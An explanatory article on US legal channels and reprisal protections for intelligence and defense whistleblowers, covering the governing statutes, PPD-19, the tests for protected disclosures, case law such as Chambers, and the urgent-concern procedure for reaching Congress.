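# Legal channels and reprisal protection for US intelligence and defense whistleblowers

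## Why people with secret work have their own whistleblower law

Whistleblowers in US intelligence and defense are government employees, contractors and members of the armed forces who report lawbreaking, waste, abuse of authority or danger to the public they encounter at work. Much of what they know is classified, and giving it to someone without authority to receive it can be a crime. Congress and the White House have so set rules for who may receive these reports, how they must be submitted, and how the people who make them are protected against dismissal, demotion or the loss of a security clearance. Intelligence personnel have their own rules, separate from the whistleblower law that covers most of the federal civil service. The main difference is that a CIA employee who suffers a reprisal cannot take the agency before an outside board and then a court, as an ordinary federal employee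 can.

### Secrecy and its overseers

The government classifies information when an authorized official judges that its release could damage national security. The three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, rank information by how bad the damage would be. To see classified information, a person needs a clearance, which is an agency's judgment that the person is trustworthy enough for a given level. The person must also have a job-related reason to see the particular document, called a need-to-know. Special access programs further limit their details to named people, and a colleague with the same clearance may not know that the program exists.

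The obvious people to consult about a complaint, such as a friend, a lawyer or the local member of Congress, usually have no authority to hear the details. Sometimes even the official whose job is to take complaints lacks that authority. Most classified jobs also require a security clearance, which the complainant's employer can suspend.

US law counts 18 agencies and offices as the intelligence community (IC). Several of them, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), sit inside the Defense Department. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads the community. Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees are the overseers that matter to a whistleblower. An inspector general is an agency's internal watchdog, who receives complaints, audits programs and investigates, but can only recommend a remedy to the agency's head. The Inspector General of the Intelligence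 Community (ICIG), in the DNI's office, does the same work across the IC. In Congress, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence oversee secret programs on behalf of other members, most of whom never see those programs.

### What the 1989 act leaves out

Most federal civilian employees rely on the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. Its central ban, now in title 5, section 2302 of the U.S. Code, forbids managers to take, withhold or threaten a personnel action because an employee disclosed what the employee reasonably believed to be evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The employee may tell anyone, including a colleague, a senator or a reporter, unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires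 the information to be kept secret.

The intelligence exclusion is in the section's definition of "agency", which omits the FBI, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the NSA, the Office of the DNI and the National Reconnaissance Office. It also omits any other unit whose principal function, as the President determines, is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The President must make that determination before the disputed personnel action, and so cannot use it to defeat an existing complaint.

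*Intelligence Whistleblower Protections*, an October 2014 brief from the Congressional Research Service, describes the protections that the excluded employees lack. An employee under the general law who suffers reprisal has an individual right to bring a claim before the Merit Systems Protection Board, a quasi-judicial body independent of the employing agency. The Board can restore the employee to the position he or she would have held, with back pay and damages for other foreseeable losses. An employee who loses there can appeal to a federal court. Intelligence employees have no right to either the Board claim or the court appeal. Their supervisors are also exempt from the separate section of title 5 on disciplining managers who retaliate, *Discipline of supervisors based on retaliation against whistleblowers*, because it excludes every element of the IC, a longer list than the one in section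 2302.

Section 2302 gives no reason for the exclusion, but the need for secrecy is a plausible one. The general law protects public disclosures and settles disputes in adversarial hearings, where the employee's lawyer will want documents and witnesses. Both are awkward when the subject is a covert program. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, a legislative history for the Congressional Research Service, accordingly describes the 1989 act as a law for employees outside the IC who work in an unclassified environment.

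Some people with secret work still come under section 2302, such as a civilian engineer at an Army laboratory who holds a Top Secret clearance. The section protects that engineer's reports to an inspector general whether or not the content is classified. It also protects some classified disclosures to Congress, if the head of an agency outside the IC classified the information and the disclosure reveals no intelligence sources or methods.

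The FBI's treatment is even harder to explain by secrecy alone, because the Merit Systems Protection Board can hear a reprisal claim from an FBI counterintelligence agent but not from a CIA officer. FBI employees are outside section 2302, but the next section of the U.S. Code, 2303, bans reprisals against them. Since December 2022 they have also been able to appeal to the Board, either from the Bureau's final decision or directly if 180 days pass without one. The Bureau belongs to the IC, and although most of its work is ordinary law enforcement, section 2303 makes no exception for the rest, such as counterintelligence.

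### Channels and bans on reprisal

Two kinds of law apply to these whistleblowers, and people often confuse the two. A channel law sets out where and how to make a report, while a reprisal law forbids officials to punish someone for making a report that way. Either kind can exist without the other, and for long periods only one did.

Despite its name, the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 (ICWPA) did not forbid reprisal against whistleblowers. It let employees and contractors report an "urgent concern", a category of serious intelligence matters defined in the statute, to the congressional intelligence committees through an inspector general. The Congressional Research Service explained that a person demoted for using this procedure had only one recourse under the act, which was to use the procedure again to tell the committees about the demotion.

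For members of the armed forces, by contrast, the U.S. Code's *Protected communications; prohibition of retaliatory personnel actions* (title 10, section 1034) bars anyone from restricting their lawful communication with a member of Congress or an inspector general, or retaliating against them for it. But DeVine points out that the section, unlike the ICWPA, has no procedure for protecting classified material in these communications. A sergeant assigned to the NSA is therefore protected by a ban on reprisal but has less guidance on how to report classified information.

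For civilian intelligence personnel, the reporting channels and the bans on reprisal are now in different statutes. Three provisions cover the channels, one each for the inspectors general of the intelligence elements, the CIA's inspector general and the ICIG. The main ban on personnel reprisals is *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* (50 U.S.C. § 3234), and a companion section deals with security clearances. The bans protect a disclosure only if it goes to a recipient on the statutory list and meets the tests for content and manner.

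### How the rules grew, 1998 to 2024

Congress and the White House built the present system piece by piece, mostly after someone found a gap in it. The dates and contents below come from DeVine and the amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

- 1998: The ICWPA created the urgent-concern route to Congress. Congress had found that the lack of one may have kept the intelligence committees from learning what they needed for oversight.
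- 2010: The intelligence authorization act for that fiscal year created the ICIG, with a general ban on reprisal for complaints to the new office. Until then no inspector general had a statutory remit across the whole community.
- 2012: Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19), which President Obama signed in October, brought the first specific ban on reprisal, for both personnel and clearance actions, and a review procedure. The 1998 act had opened a channel and left its users exposed.
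- 2014: Title VI of the fiscal 2014 intelligence act put the ban into statute and expressly protected disclosures to the intelligence committees and their members. A later president could have revoked the directive with a signature.
- 2018: A surveillance law that took effect in January extended the ban to the employees of intelligence contractors, whom PPD-19's personnel protections and the 2014 act had both passed over.
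- March 2022: The fiscal 2022 act gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, and it extended the ban to threats of reprisal. The Justice Department had overridden the ICIG's judgment on that question in 2019, in the case of the complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president.
- December 2022: The fiscal 2023 act removed the requirement that an urgent concern involve classified information. For complaints to the ICIG it also removed the requirement that the matter fall within the DNI's authority, a limit on which the Justice Department had relied in 2019.

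The gap in protection for contractors stayed in public view the longest. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked at the NSA for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, gave classified documents to journalists and said that official channels offered no protection to someone in his position. By DeVine's account of the law, he was partly right. Contractors could use the 1998 channel, but no specific ban on reprisal covered them until January 2018, more than four years after his disclosures. The legislative history doesn't establish whether such a ban would have changed his decision.

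Changes since 2022 have been small. In December 2024 Congress clarified that an employee may go to the inspector general of the intelligence element as well as that of the parent agency. The table of contents of the intelligence act for fiscal 2026, Division F of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), lists no section on whistleblower protection. The closest provision requires analysts' annual training to now include how to report bias or politicization in intelligence products.

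### Which law covers whom

A whistleblower's rights depend on who employs them and, for contractors, on which agency the work is for. The table lists the main ban on personnel reprisals for each group. Separate rules cover security clearance decisions.

| Who | Ban on reprisal | Who handles a claim first | Outside board or court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of one of the six named intelligence agencies, or of another unit the President has designated | 50 U.S. Code § 3234(b) | Inspector general, under procedures the President must provide | None |
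| Employee of a contractor to one of those agencies | 50 U.S. Code § 3234(c) | Also under procedures the President must provide | None |
| Service member, including one assigned to an intelligence agency | 10 U.S. Code § 1034 | Inspector general, then the secretary of the military department | Records correction board within the department; the section sets out no route to court |
| Defense civilian outside the intelligence agencies | 5 U.S. Code § 2302(b)(8) | Office of Special Counsel, a federal investigating agency | Merit Systems Protection Board, then a federal appeals court |
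| Employee of a Defense contractor, except on intelligence work | 10 U.S. Code § 4701 | Defense Department inspector general, then the head of the agency | Federal district court, with a jury if either side asks |

The first row covers fewer employees than the phrase "intelligence community" suggests. The 2014 statute names only six elements, which are the agencies that section 2302 leaves out, minus the FBI, though DeVine reads it as covering every element except the FBI's intelligence branch. An employee of any other element is covered only if the President has determined that the unit's principal function is foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The same determination removes the unit from section 2302. Without it, an analyst in a small departmental intelligence office keeps the right to go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, so on paper she is better protected than her counterpart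 at the CIA.

Section 3234 is now somewhat closer to the general law. It originally left enforcement to the President without further guidance. Since March 2022, the President has had to provide for enforcement consistent, "to the fullest extent possible", with the procedures used for ordinary federal employees. That wording still does not give intelligence employees a hearing before the Board or a right to sue.

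The largest difference in the table is between the two groups of contractors. Suppose an engineer whose company maintains radios for the Army reports a dangerous defect. If the company fires her, she can complain to the Defense Department's inspector general, and the head of the agency can order the company to reinstate her with back pay. If the agency head refuses relief, or 210 days pass without an order, she can sue in federal court and have a jury hear the case. If she worked on the same company's contract with the NSA, she would have to rely on section 3234, which doesn't provide a jury trial, even if she reported the same defect. This is because section 4701 of the U.S. Code excludes disclosures by an intelligence contractor's employee if they relate to an intelligence element's activity, or if she learned the facts while serving such an element.

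None of the laws in the table protects a person who gives classified information to the press.

The DoD Office of Inspector General investigates complaints under most of these laws within the Defense Department. According to its *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigations* page, it takes complaints from service members, civilian employees (including those in Defense intelligence), contractors' employees and everyone in the department with access to classified information. It also reviews reprisal investigations carried out by the military services and Defense agencies. A soldier, an NSA analyst and a contractor's engineer can therefore all complain to the same office, which must determine which statute applies to each of them before it can decide whether anyone broke it.

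## What makes a disclosure protected

A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids reprisal. To be protected, a report by a civilian intelligence employee normally has to meet three tests. It must concern one of five kinds of wrongdoing or danger (content), go to someone on a statutory list (recipient), and get there lawfully (manner). An NSA employee who gives a newspaper evidence of a crime fails the recipient test. An employee who complains to the inspector general only that her boss has poor judgment probably fails the content test.

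These tests appear in the White House's *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012), known as PPD-19, and in sections 3234 (personnel actions) and 3341(j) (security clearances) of title 50. Because the three texts are worded differently, the law can bar an agency from firing someone over a report without clearly barring it from revoking that person's clearance over the same report.

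### Content

To be protected under section 3234 of the U.S. Code, an employee must disclose information that he or she "reasonably believes evidences" a violation of law, mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a danger to the public.

"A violation of any Federal law, rule, or regulation" is the easiest category to apply. It sets no threshold of seriousness, so a breach of a regulation counts as well as a crime. For contractors' employees, the section expressly covers evidence that a colleague looked at or shared classified information without authorization. The parallel civil-service law also covers violations that haven't happened yet if the employee reasonably believes they are imminent.

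In March 2022, Congress removed "gross" from "gross mismanagement" in the clause on contractors' employees and in the U.S. Code section on clearances. The change was narrow because Section 3234 had used the plain word "mismanagement" for agency employees since 2014. The same wording appears in ODNI's *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections*, a compilation that includes amendments up to January 2018. Before the 2022 act, a Defense Intelligence Agency employee who reported ordinary mismanagement was protected against dismissal, but the clearance section did not cover the report. PPD-19 protects only reports of "gross mismanagement".

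The civil-service and military laws still protect disclosures of mismanagement only if the mismanagement is gross. In civil-service cases, a lawful policy counts as gross mismanagement only if reasonable people could not debate that it was a mistake. The bar should be lower for intelligence personnel because their statute omits the word "gross", but how much lower is unclear because the statute does not define mismanagement.

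Waste must still be "gross" to qualify. The Merit Systems Protection Board describes a gross waste of funds as a more than debatable expense that is "significantly out of proportion to the benefit" the government could reasonably expect. An expensive project with a plausible purpose will usually not meet this standard.

The statutes also leave "abuse of authority" undefined. In ordinary usage, it means using official power for an improper end, such as taking revenge or rewarding a friend. Not every unfair act by a manager qualifies. Teresa Chambers, a police chief whose case did much to define "danger", also complained that her supervisor had slandered her and revealed a reprimand he had promised to keep confidential. The Board found that neither act was an abuse of authority.

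The words "reasonably believes" apply to all five categories, so a disclosure can qualify even if the employee is mistaken. Section 3234 does not define the words, but the civil-service provision in the U.S. Code does. Under that provision, a belief is reasonable if a "disinterested observer" could reach the same conclusion from the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily find out. A sincere fear can therefore fail the test, for instance if the employee could have dispelled it by reading a report already on her desk.

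### How specific and how near a danger must be

The phrase "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" needs limits because almost any government policy puts somebody at some risk. Congress used the phrase in both the intelligence statutes and the civil-service law, but the decisions that interpret it come from civil-service cases. Later decisions rely on *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews Merit Systems Protection Board decisions.

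Chambers was chief of the United States Park Police. In 2003 the White House budget office decided not to seek more money for her force, and she told a Washington Post reporter and a House appropriations staffer how she thought this would affect the parks and parkways around Washington. The Interior Department put her on leave and removed her in July 2004. The Board held that she had merely disagreed with a policy. It reasoned that such a disagreement is protected only when the policy's legitimacy is "not debatable among reasonable people".

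The Federal Circuit ruled that the Board had applied the test for gross mismanagement to a claim about danger. The statute lists the two separately, and someone who objects to a policy may also be disclosing a danger that results from it. The court acknowledged the difficulty, since every police budget trades some risks against others. It still declined to treat all such risks as policy matters, and it gave three factors for deciding when a danger is substantial and specific enough:

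- How likely the harm is. A danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not qualify.
- How soon the harm may come. A harm likely in the immediate or near future counts for much more than one likely only in the distant future.
- How bad the harm would be. Likelihood and timing affect whether the danger is specific, while the potential consequences affect whether it is substantial.

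The court also quoted two examples from a 1978 Senate report. The law does not protect an Environmental Protection Agency employee's complaint that the agency isn't doing enough for the environment, but it does protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer's allegation that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate. The engineer has identified a particular piece of equipment and a way it could fail.

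Chambers eventually won. The Employment Law Group's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, a law firm's summary of the case, says the Federal Circuit found her disclosure protected. She had disclosed that accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway while it was short of officers, so she had named a specific road and a problem that people could already measure. According to FindLaw's *Chambers v. Dep't of the Interior* (2010), the court did not overturn three misconduct charges, but it told the Board to reconsider the penalty and whether the department would have taken the same action without her protected disclosures. JURIST's *Employee protection board orders reinstatement of US Park Police chief* (2011) reported that in January 2011, more than seven years after the interview, the Board ordered the department to reinstate her within 20 days and pay her what it owed, with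 interest.

In another case, a medical professional named Wadhwa listed security gaps at a hospital and linked them to at least two incidents in which patients had threatened staff with serious injury. The Merit Systems Protection Board accepted that the danger was specific and held that the prospect of bodily injury to staff was enough to make it substantial, without requiring an actual injury.

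The Federal Circuit's *Standley v. Merit Systems Protection Board* (2017) reached the opposite result in a case much closer to national security work. Vaughn Standley, an engineer in the Energy Department's office for detecting nuclear detonations, urged his supervisor to field the third version of a satellite sensor that detects nuclear explosions in space. The supervisor was considering cutting its funding. Standley later failed to get a promotion and claimed reprisal. He argued that without the sensor the country might lose its ability to detect nuclear detonations, which would endanger the public.

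The Board agreed that a weaker detection system could affect public safety, but found that Standley had not quantified the harm or its likelihood, or shown "more than a possibility occurring at an undefined point in the future". The Federal Circuit saw no error. It also held that funding the sensor was a discretionary decision for an interagency process, and that the law he cited required the Secretary of Defense to maintain the detection capability but did not prescribe a particular device.

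*Standley* has limited authority even in civil-service law. The decision is nonprecedential, Standley argued the appeal without a lawyer, and he did not contest the Board's findings on danger. But it shows that a warning about a rare catastrophe can fail for lack of evidence on likelihood and timing, even when the possible harm is enormous. Someone warning about an AI system that has not yet caused harm would face the same problem.

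These decisions do not bind an agency handling a claim under section 3234, because they interpret a different statute and come from bodies that do not hear such claims. An inspector general still has strong reasons to follow them and apply the *Chambers* factors, since Congress used identical words in both statutes and wants enforcement to follow civil-service practice as far as possible. But if an inspector general read "danger" more narrowly, the employee would have no ordinary appeal to a court.

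### Recipient

Section 3234 protects a disclosure to the DNI, the ICIG, the appropriate inspector general of the agency or intelligence element, a supervisor in the employee's chain of command, or a supervisor elsewhere in the agency who is responsible for the subject. It also protects a disclosure to either intelligence committee or any of its members. The DNI and the agency head may designate other employees to receive disclosures. Since December 2022, the list for contractors' employees has also included responsible supervisors at their own company, up to its head.

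PPD-19 did not list the intelligence committees among the recipients of protected disclosures. It protected employees who went to them only if they followed the urgent-concern procedure, which covers a narrower class of matters. The Congressional Research Service lists the committees and their members among the recipients in the 2014 statute, so an employee could now go to them directly and still be protected against dismissal.

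PPD-19 covers a report to any supervisor in the chain of command, but the 2014 statute mentioned only the head of the agency and that person's designees. For almost eight years, until Congress fixed the omission in March 2022, someone who told only her branch chief had to rely on the directive.

| Recipient | PPD-19 | Personnel actions (§ 3234) | Clearances (§ 3341(j)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor in the chain of command | Yes | Since March 2022 | Since March 2022 |
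| Supervisor outside the chain who is responsible for the subject | No | Since March 2022 | Since March 2022 |
| Head of the agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agency's inspector general | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ICIG | Yes | Yes | Not named, but the section covers "the Inspector General of an agency" |
| DNI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence committee or its member, outside the urgent-concern procedure | No | Yes | No |
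| Any other member of Congress | No | No | No |
| Reporter | No | No | No |

The most serious gap is in the last column. Suppose a CIA employee takes evidence of lawbreaking directly to a member of the Senate intelligence committee. Section 3234 forbids the CIA to fire him for it, but the list in section 3341(j), which covers clearance actions, doesn't include the committee. Under section 3341(j), nothing in the ban "shall be construed to authorize" a clearance action against an employee who lawfully discloses information to Congress. The employee could cite this rule as evidence of Congress's intent, but it doesn't forbid the action, so a cautious employee would also report to an inspector general.

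### Manner

Both statutes protect only a "lawful disclosure", and neither defines "lawful". At a minimum, the employee must follow the rules for handling classified information. A report to the right inspector general could still go unprotected if the employee sent Top Secret details from a home email account.

The meaning of "lawful" is less clear when an employee gives classified information directly to a member of an intelligence committee. The executive branch has long maintained that the President may control such disclosures. The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Protections for Classified Disclosures* (1998), testimony to the House intelligence committee, called a Senate bill unconstitutional because it would have taken from the President the decision on how, when and under what circumstances members of Congress receive certain classified information. The testimony accepted a House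 bill that left room for that authority. The statute does not settle whether a direct disclosure needs the agency's approval. An agency that still held the executive branch's view could argue that a disclosure without approval was not lawful, even though section 3234 lists the recipient. The employee could answer that Congress added the committees to the list in 2014 so that employees could talk to them.

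A disclosure can be protected even if the employee makes it orally, off duty, long after the events, or as part of normal job duties. It can repeat information already disclosed or go to a supervisor who took part in the activity. The civil-service and military laws also state that the person's motive does not matter. The intelligence statutes omit motive from their list of factors that do not disqualify a disclosure, but their definitions do not require a good motive.

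Section 3234 also protects lawful disclosures made in connection with a complaint or appeal, testimony for a colleague who is pursuing one, or cooperation with an inspector general's investigation. These disclosures do not have to meet the content test, but they are protected only if the employee does not unlawfully reveal classified information.

### Disagreements, grievances and leaks

DeVine, relying on guidance from the DNI's office, reports that the protections do not apply to policy disputes, management disagreements or personal grievances. Section 3234 does not state these exclusions, but they follow from the content test, because a person who only thinks a decision is unwise has no evidence of any of the five categories.

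The civil-service law expressly excludes communications about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority" from the definition of a disclosure, unless the employee reasonably believes that the communication is evidence of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger. A policy disagreement can therefore be a protected disclosure if it contains such evidence, as *Chambers* held. The urgent-concern definition excludes "differences of opinion concerning public policy matters" without a similar exception.

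A personal grievance concerns the employee's own treatment, such as a poor evaluation or a refused transfer. It isn't whistleblowing, even if the employee works on secret programs. Since March 2022, however, section 3234 has forbidden reprisal for a lawful disclosure that an employee makes while exercising a formal grievance right.

For intelligence personnel, a disclosure to a reporter fails the recipient test even if the information is unclassified, because section 3234 does not list reporters as recipients. The rule is less strict for the rest of the civil service, where Chambers won protection for unclassified remarks to a newspaper. If an employee of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave a reporter unclassified facts about a dangerous building, section 3234 would not protect her.

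### Three invented cases

A supervisor at the Defense Intelligence Agency orders an analyst to search an intelligence database for information about the supervisor's former husband, an American with no connection to any investigation. The analyst reports the order to the agency's inspector general in a secure office. He reasonably believes that the order breaks the law, and it also looks like an abuse of authority. His report meets all three tests, so section 3234 protects it. If he also refuses to run the search, section 3234 does not expressly protect the refusal. The civil-service law protects employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation, but it excludes his agency.

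A budget analyst at the National Reconnaissance Office finds that the agency has paid for three years of maintenance on an antenna it no longer owns. This is good evidence of mismanagement and, if the sums are large, of gross waste. She can safely tell her supervisor or the inspector general. If she goes straight to a member of the House intelligence committee, she is protected against dismissal, but protection for her clearance is less certain. Her own senator, who sits on neither intelligence committee, is not on the list of authorized recipients. Her case would be weaker if the antenna were in use and she merely thought a commercial service would be cheaper, because that choice is debatable and she would have to show that the agency had managed it badly.

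Suppose a CIA officer learns that the agency flies surveillance aircraft at night, without lights, near a civilian airport. The rules allow the flights, and the agency's lawyers have approved them. If she writes to the inspector general that the program is reckless and its intelligence isn't worth the risk, she is expressing a policy disagreement, which is not protected even though the inspector general is a proper recipient. Suppose she instead reports that the aircraft came within 200 feet of passenger planes three times last month and that the schedule has not changed. The program is still lawful, but she has identified a place, a pattern and a harm that could happen any night, which amount to a substantial and specific danger under the *Chambers* factors.

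### Service members and Defense civilians

Members of the armed forces have a much wider choice of recipients. Section 1034 of the U.S. Code bans reprisal for lawful communication with any member of Congress, not just those on an intelligence committee. Lawful communication with a member of Congress or an inspector general is protected whatever its subject, so a sergeant may write to her senator about a policy she dislikes. She may not include classified details that the senator has no authority to receive, because the section excludes unlawful communications.

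The content test applies when a service member reports to someone else, such as the chain of command, a military investigator or a court-martial. The categories resemble those for civilians, with "gross mismanagement" in place of "mismanagement". They expressly include sexual assault, sexual harassment and unlawful discrimination, as well as threats by another service member or a federal employee to kill or seriously injure people or to damage property. Section 1034 requires an inspector general to look into a reprisal claim only when the original communication concerned one of these categories. A sergeant whose commander punished her for a letter about policy could invoke the ban on reprisal, but the section would not require the inspector general to look into her claim.

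The military ban also applies earlier, covering service members who are still preparing a communication. It extends to those whose superiors perceive them as making or preparing one. A commander who demotes a sergeant because he mistakenly believes she wrote to Congress has therefore broken the law.

Civil-service protections cover a Defense civilian outside the intelligence agencies, such as an engineer at a Navy laboratory, so he can generally disclose unclassified information to anyone, as Chambers did. He can take classified information to an inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel, or an employee whom the agency head has designated to receive it.

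Section 2302(b)(8)(C) of the civil-service law protects disclosures of unclassified information to Congress, including any of its committees. It protects disclosures of classified information only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and the disclosure does not reveal intelligence sources and methods. The Defense Department is not itself an element of the intelligence community, so a department engineer could tell the House Armed Services Committee about a defect in a missile whose design the Secretary of Defense had classified. The engineer could not rely on this provision if the evidence came from an NSA intercept. Officials below the secretary make many classification decisions, and it is unclear whether the provision covers information they classify, because it refers only to "the head of an agency".

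The engineer's clearance comes under different rules from his job. PPD-19 bans reprisals against clearances even outside the IC, so *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, a guide for federal employees, directs people who suspect such a reprisal to their agency's inspector general under that directive. Section 3341(j) also bans these reprisals outside the IC. But neither PPD-19 nor section 3341(j) lists the Armed Services Committee as a recipient of protected disclosures. If the engineer tells the committee about the missile, civil-service law forbids the Navy to dismiss him for it, but the two bans on clearance reprisals do not cover his disclosure.

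## The urgent-concern route to Congress

An urgent concern is a serious intelligence matter that officials must pass on to Congress if an inspector general finds the report credible. The ICWPA created this route in 1998 for employees and contractors. Most other protected disclosures can end with a supervisor or an inspector general, but a credible urgent concern must go to the Senate and House intelligence committees, normally within about three weeks of the employee confirming that he or she wants Congress to know. The head of an agency forwards the complaint and therefore reads it before Congress does.

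### What counts as an urgent concern

PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, an April 2026 copy of section 3033 of title 50 on a website that republishes federal statutes, has the current definition. Any of the following is an urgent concern:

- A serious or flagrant problem, abuse, deficiency, or violation of law or executive order in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity. It must be a matter of national security and not a difference of opinion about public policy.
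- A false statement to Congress, or a willful withholding of information from Congress, on a material fact about the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity.
- Reprisal, or a threat of reprisal, against an employee for reporting an urgent concern.

A serious deficiency can be an urgent concern even if everyone followed the law and the agency's rules, as when an agency still relies on a missile-warning system that has failed its last four tests. But the problem must be "serious or flagrant", a higher bar than in section 3234, which protects reports of ordinary mismanagement. It must also relate to an intelligence activity, which rules out fraud in an Army truck contract.

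A false statement to Congress can be an urgent concern even when the underlying program is lawful and well run. If an agency tells the House committee that it closed a program in June, an analyst who knows the program is still running has an urgent concern, because the committee is relying on a false account. In the definition, "willful" applies only to withholding, and it is unclear from the definition whether an honest mistake counts as a false statement.

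The reprisal category covers only people punished for reporting an urgent concern. It does not cover an employee whose boss demoted her for telling a branch chief about waste. In section 3033, the definition of the category also cites the wrong paragraph, because Congress renumbered the section's ban on reprisal in December 2024 without updating the citation. The old number now belongs to a rule about classified disclosures. An inspector general would presumably still read the citation as referring to the ban, as Congress intended.

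### The inspector general's sole authority

Since March 2022, the inspector general who receives a complaint has had "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide whether it is an urgent concern. Agency lawyers may still disagree, but they can no longer reclassify the complaint, as they could when the Justice Department's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) rejected the ICIG's view that the Ukraine complaint was an urgent concern. The department reasoned that President Trump's call did not relate to an intelligence activity under the DNI's authority.

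The December 2022 amendments removed the reference to the DNI's authority, but an urgent concern must still relate to an intelligence activity. A lawyer could therefore repeat part of the 2019 argument, although the inspector general would now decide whether to accept it.

### Why copies of section 416 are out of date

In the official U.S. Code, section 416 of title 5, which covers the Defense intelligence agencies among others, still has the old definition. It limits the serious-problem category to an intelligence activity "involving classified information", and the sole-authority rule is missing from the main text. PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, a copy dated September 2026, has the same wording.

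The main text of section 416 omits two 2022 amendments because of an accident of timing. Section 416 used to be section 8H of the Inspector General Act of 1978. Congress amended section 8H in March 2022 and again on December 23, 2022. Four days after the second amendment, a law reorganizing title 5 repealed section 8H and reenacted it as section 416, using the text as of October 19, 2021.

Both amendments are still the law. Under the House bill that reorganized this part of the U.S. Code, a law passed after October 19, 2021 that amends an old section is deemed to amend the new one too. The official note under section 416 cites that provision and prints both amendments. DeVine likewise treats the definition as substantively the same in all the urgent-concern statutes, with no requirement that the matter involve classified information. An official who turned away an NSA employee because nothing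 in her complaint was classified would be relying on superseded text.

### The steps and the clock

Sections 416 and 3033 set out nearly the same procedure:

1. The employee gives an inspector general a written complaint. The inspector general must provide reasonable help with this. If the employee cannot submit it in writing, the inspector general must write down the oral complaint and treat that record as the submission.
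2. The employee confirms to the inspector general that he or she intends to report the matter to Congress. This starts a 14-day period in which the inspector general must decide whether the complaint "appears credible".
3. The inspector general sends the complaint and the finding to the head of the agency or, under section 3033, to the DNI.
4. The agency head or the DNI has seven days to forward everything to the intelligence committees, and may add comments.

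The inspector general must tell the employee about each action within three days.

The confirmation step dates from December 2024. Before then, the 14 days began when the inspector general received the complaint, and ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* still gives that rule. An employee who relied on it could file a complaint, wait two weeks and hear nothing, because the 14 days had never begun. It would be safer for the complaint to state that the employee intends to tell Congress, and to ask the inspector general to acknowledge that statement in writing.

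Suppose an NSA analyst gives a written complaint to the NSA's inspector general on March 1. As a designee of the Defense Department's inspector general, that office has until March 8 to pass the complaint on. On March 10, the analyst confirms to the Defense inspector general that she intends to report to Congress. That date counts as the first day, so the credibility finding is due by March 23. If the Defense inspector general sends the complaint to the agency head on March 23, the agency head must forward it by March 30.

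"Appears credible" is a modest standard. The inspector general has two weeks to judge whether the complaint deserves Congress's attention, and that is rarely enough time to establish whether the complaint is true. The statutes do not require the employee to have witnessed the events.

The statutes are less clear about what happens to a complaint that fails this test. Read literally, both sections require the inspector general to notify the agency head of the determination either way, and require the agency head to forward whatever the inspector general sends. But they also let the employee contact the committees directly if the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, and that right would have little purpose if the agency head already had to forward the complaint. DeVine reads the duty to transmit as covering only credible complaints. Past practice went further than that reading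 requires. Michael Atkinson, then the ICIG, told the House intelligence committee in September 2019 that DNIs had previously arranged for the committees to receive even complaints that the ICIG had found not to be urgent concerns.

### Direct contact when the inspector general does not help

If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may take it to either or both of the intelligence committees. The employee must first send the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of the planned contact. The employee must then obtain and follow the agency head's instructions on how to contact the committees securely, known as the security direction.

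The agency head has seven days to forward a credible complaint but no deadline for giving a security direction. The Debrief's *Whistleblower Complaint Shakes Intelligence Community Amid Allegations of Wrongdoing* points out this gap in covering a 2025 complaint against DNI Tulsi Gabbard, whose own office had to provide the direction. Because the statutes require the employee to obtain the direction before contacting Congress, an agency head can delay the contact by not answering.

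The statutes also leave a gap when the inspector general finds a complaint credible but the agency head fails to forward it to Congress. The agency head has broken a clear duty, but the statutes do not expressly let the employee contact Congress directly in response. They allow direct contact only because of something the inspector general did or failed to do.

The employee may, without anyone's permission, tell any member or staff member of either intelligence committee that a complaint exists and when the inspector general received it. This right does not cover describing the contents, but a committee that knows the date can work out when the complaint should arrive and ask questions if it doesn't.

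No court can review what an inspector general or agency head does under these steps. An employee cannot sue to overturn a finding that the complaint is not credible, or to challenge a security direction that makes contact impractical. The rule also helps complainants, because an accused official cannot ask a judge to overturn a finding that the complaint is credible. The statutes bar review of "an action taken", so a lawyer might argue that a complete failure to act is not covered. That argument would be hard to win, since federal administrative law usually treats a failure to act as a kind of action. In practice, the committees have to enforce the deadlines themselves, through hearings, subpoenas and control of the agency's budget.

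### Three parallel statutes

The procedure appears in three places because different laws created the inspectors general.

| | 5 U.S. Code § 416 | 50 U.S. Code § 3517 | 50 U.S. Code § 3033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | Staff and contractors of the Defense intelligence agencies, the FBI and other units the President has designated | CIA staff and contractors | Staff and contractors of any intelligence element |
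| Inspector general | Defense Department, Justice Department or other appropriate inspector general | CIA inspector general | ICIG |
| Who forwards the complaint | Head of the agency | CIA director | DNI |
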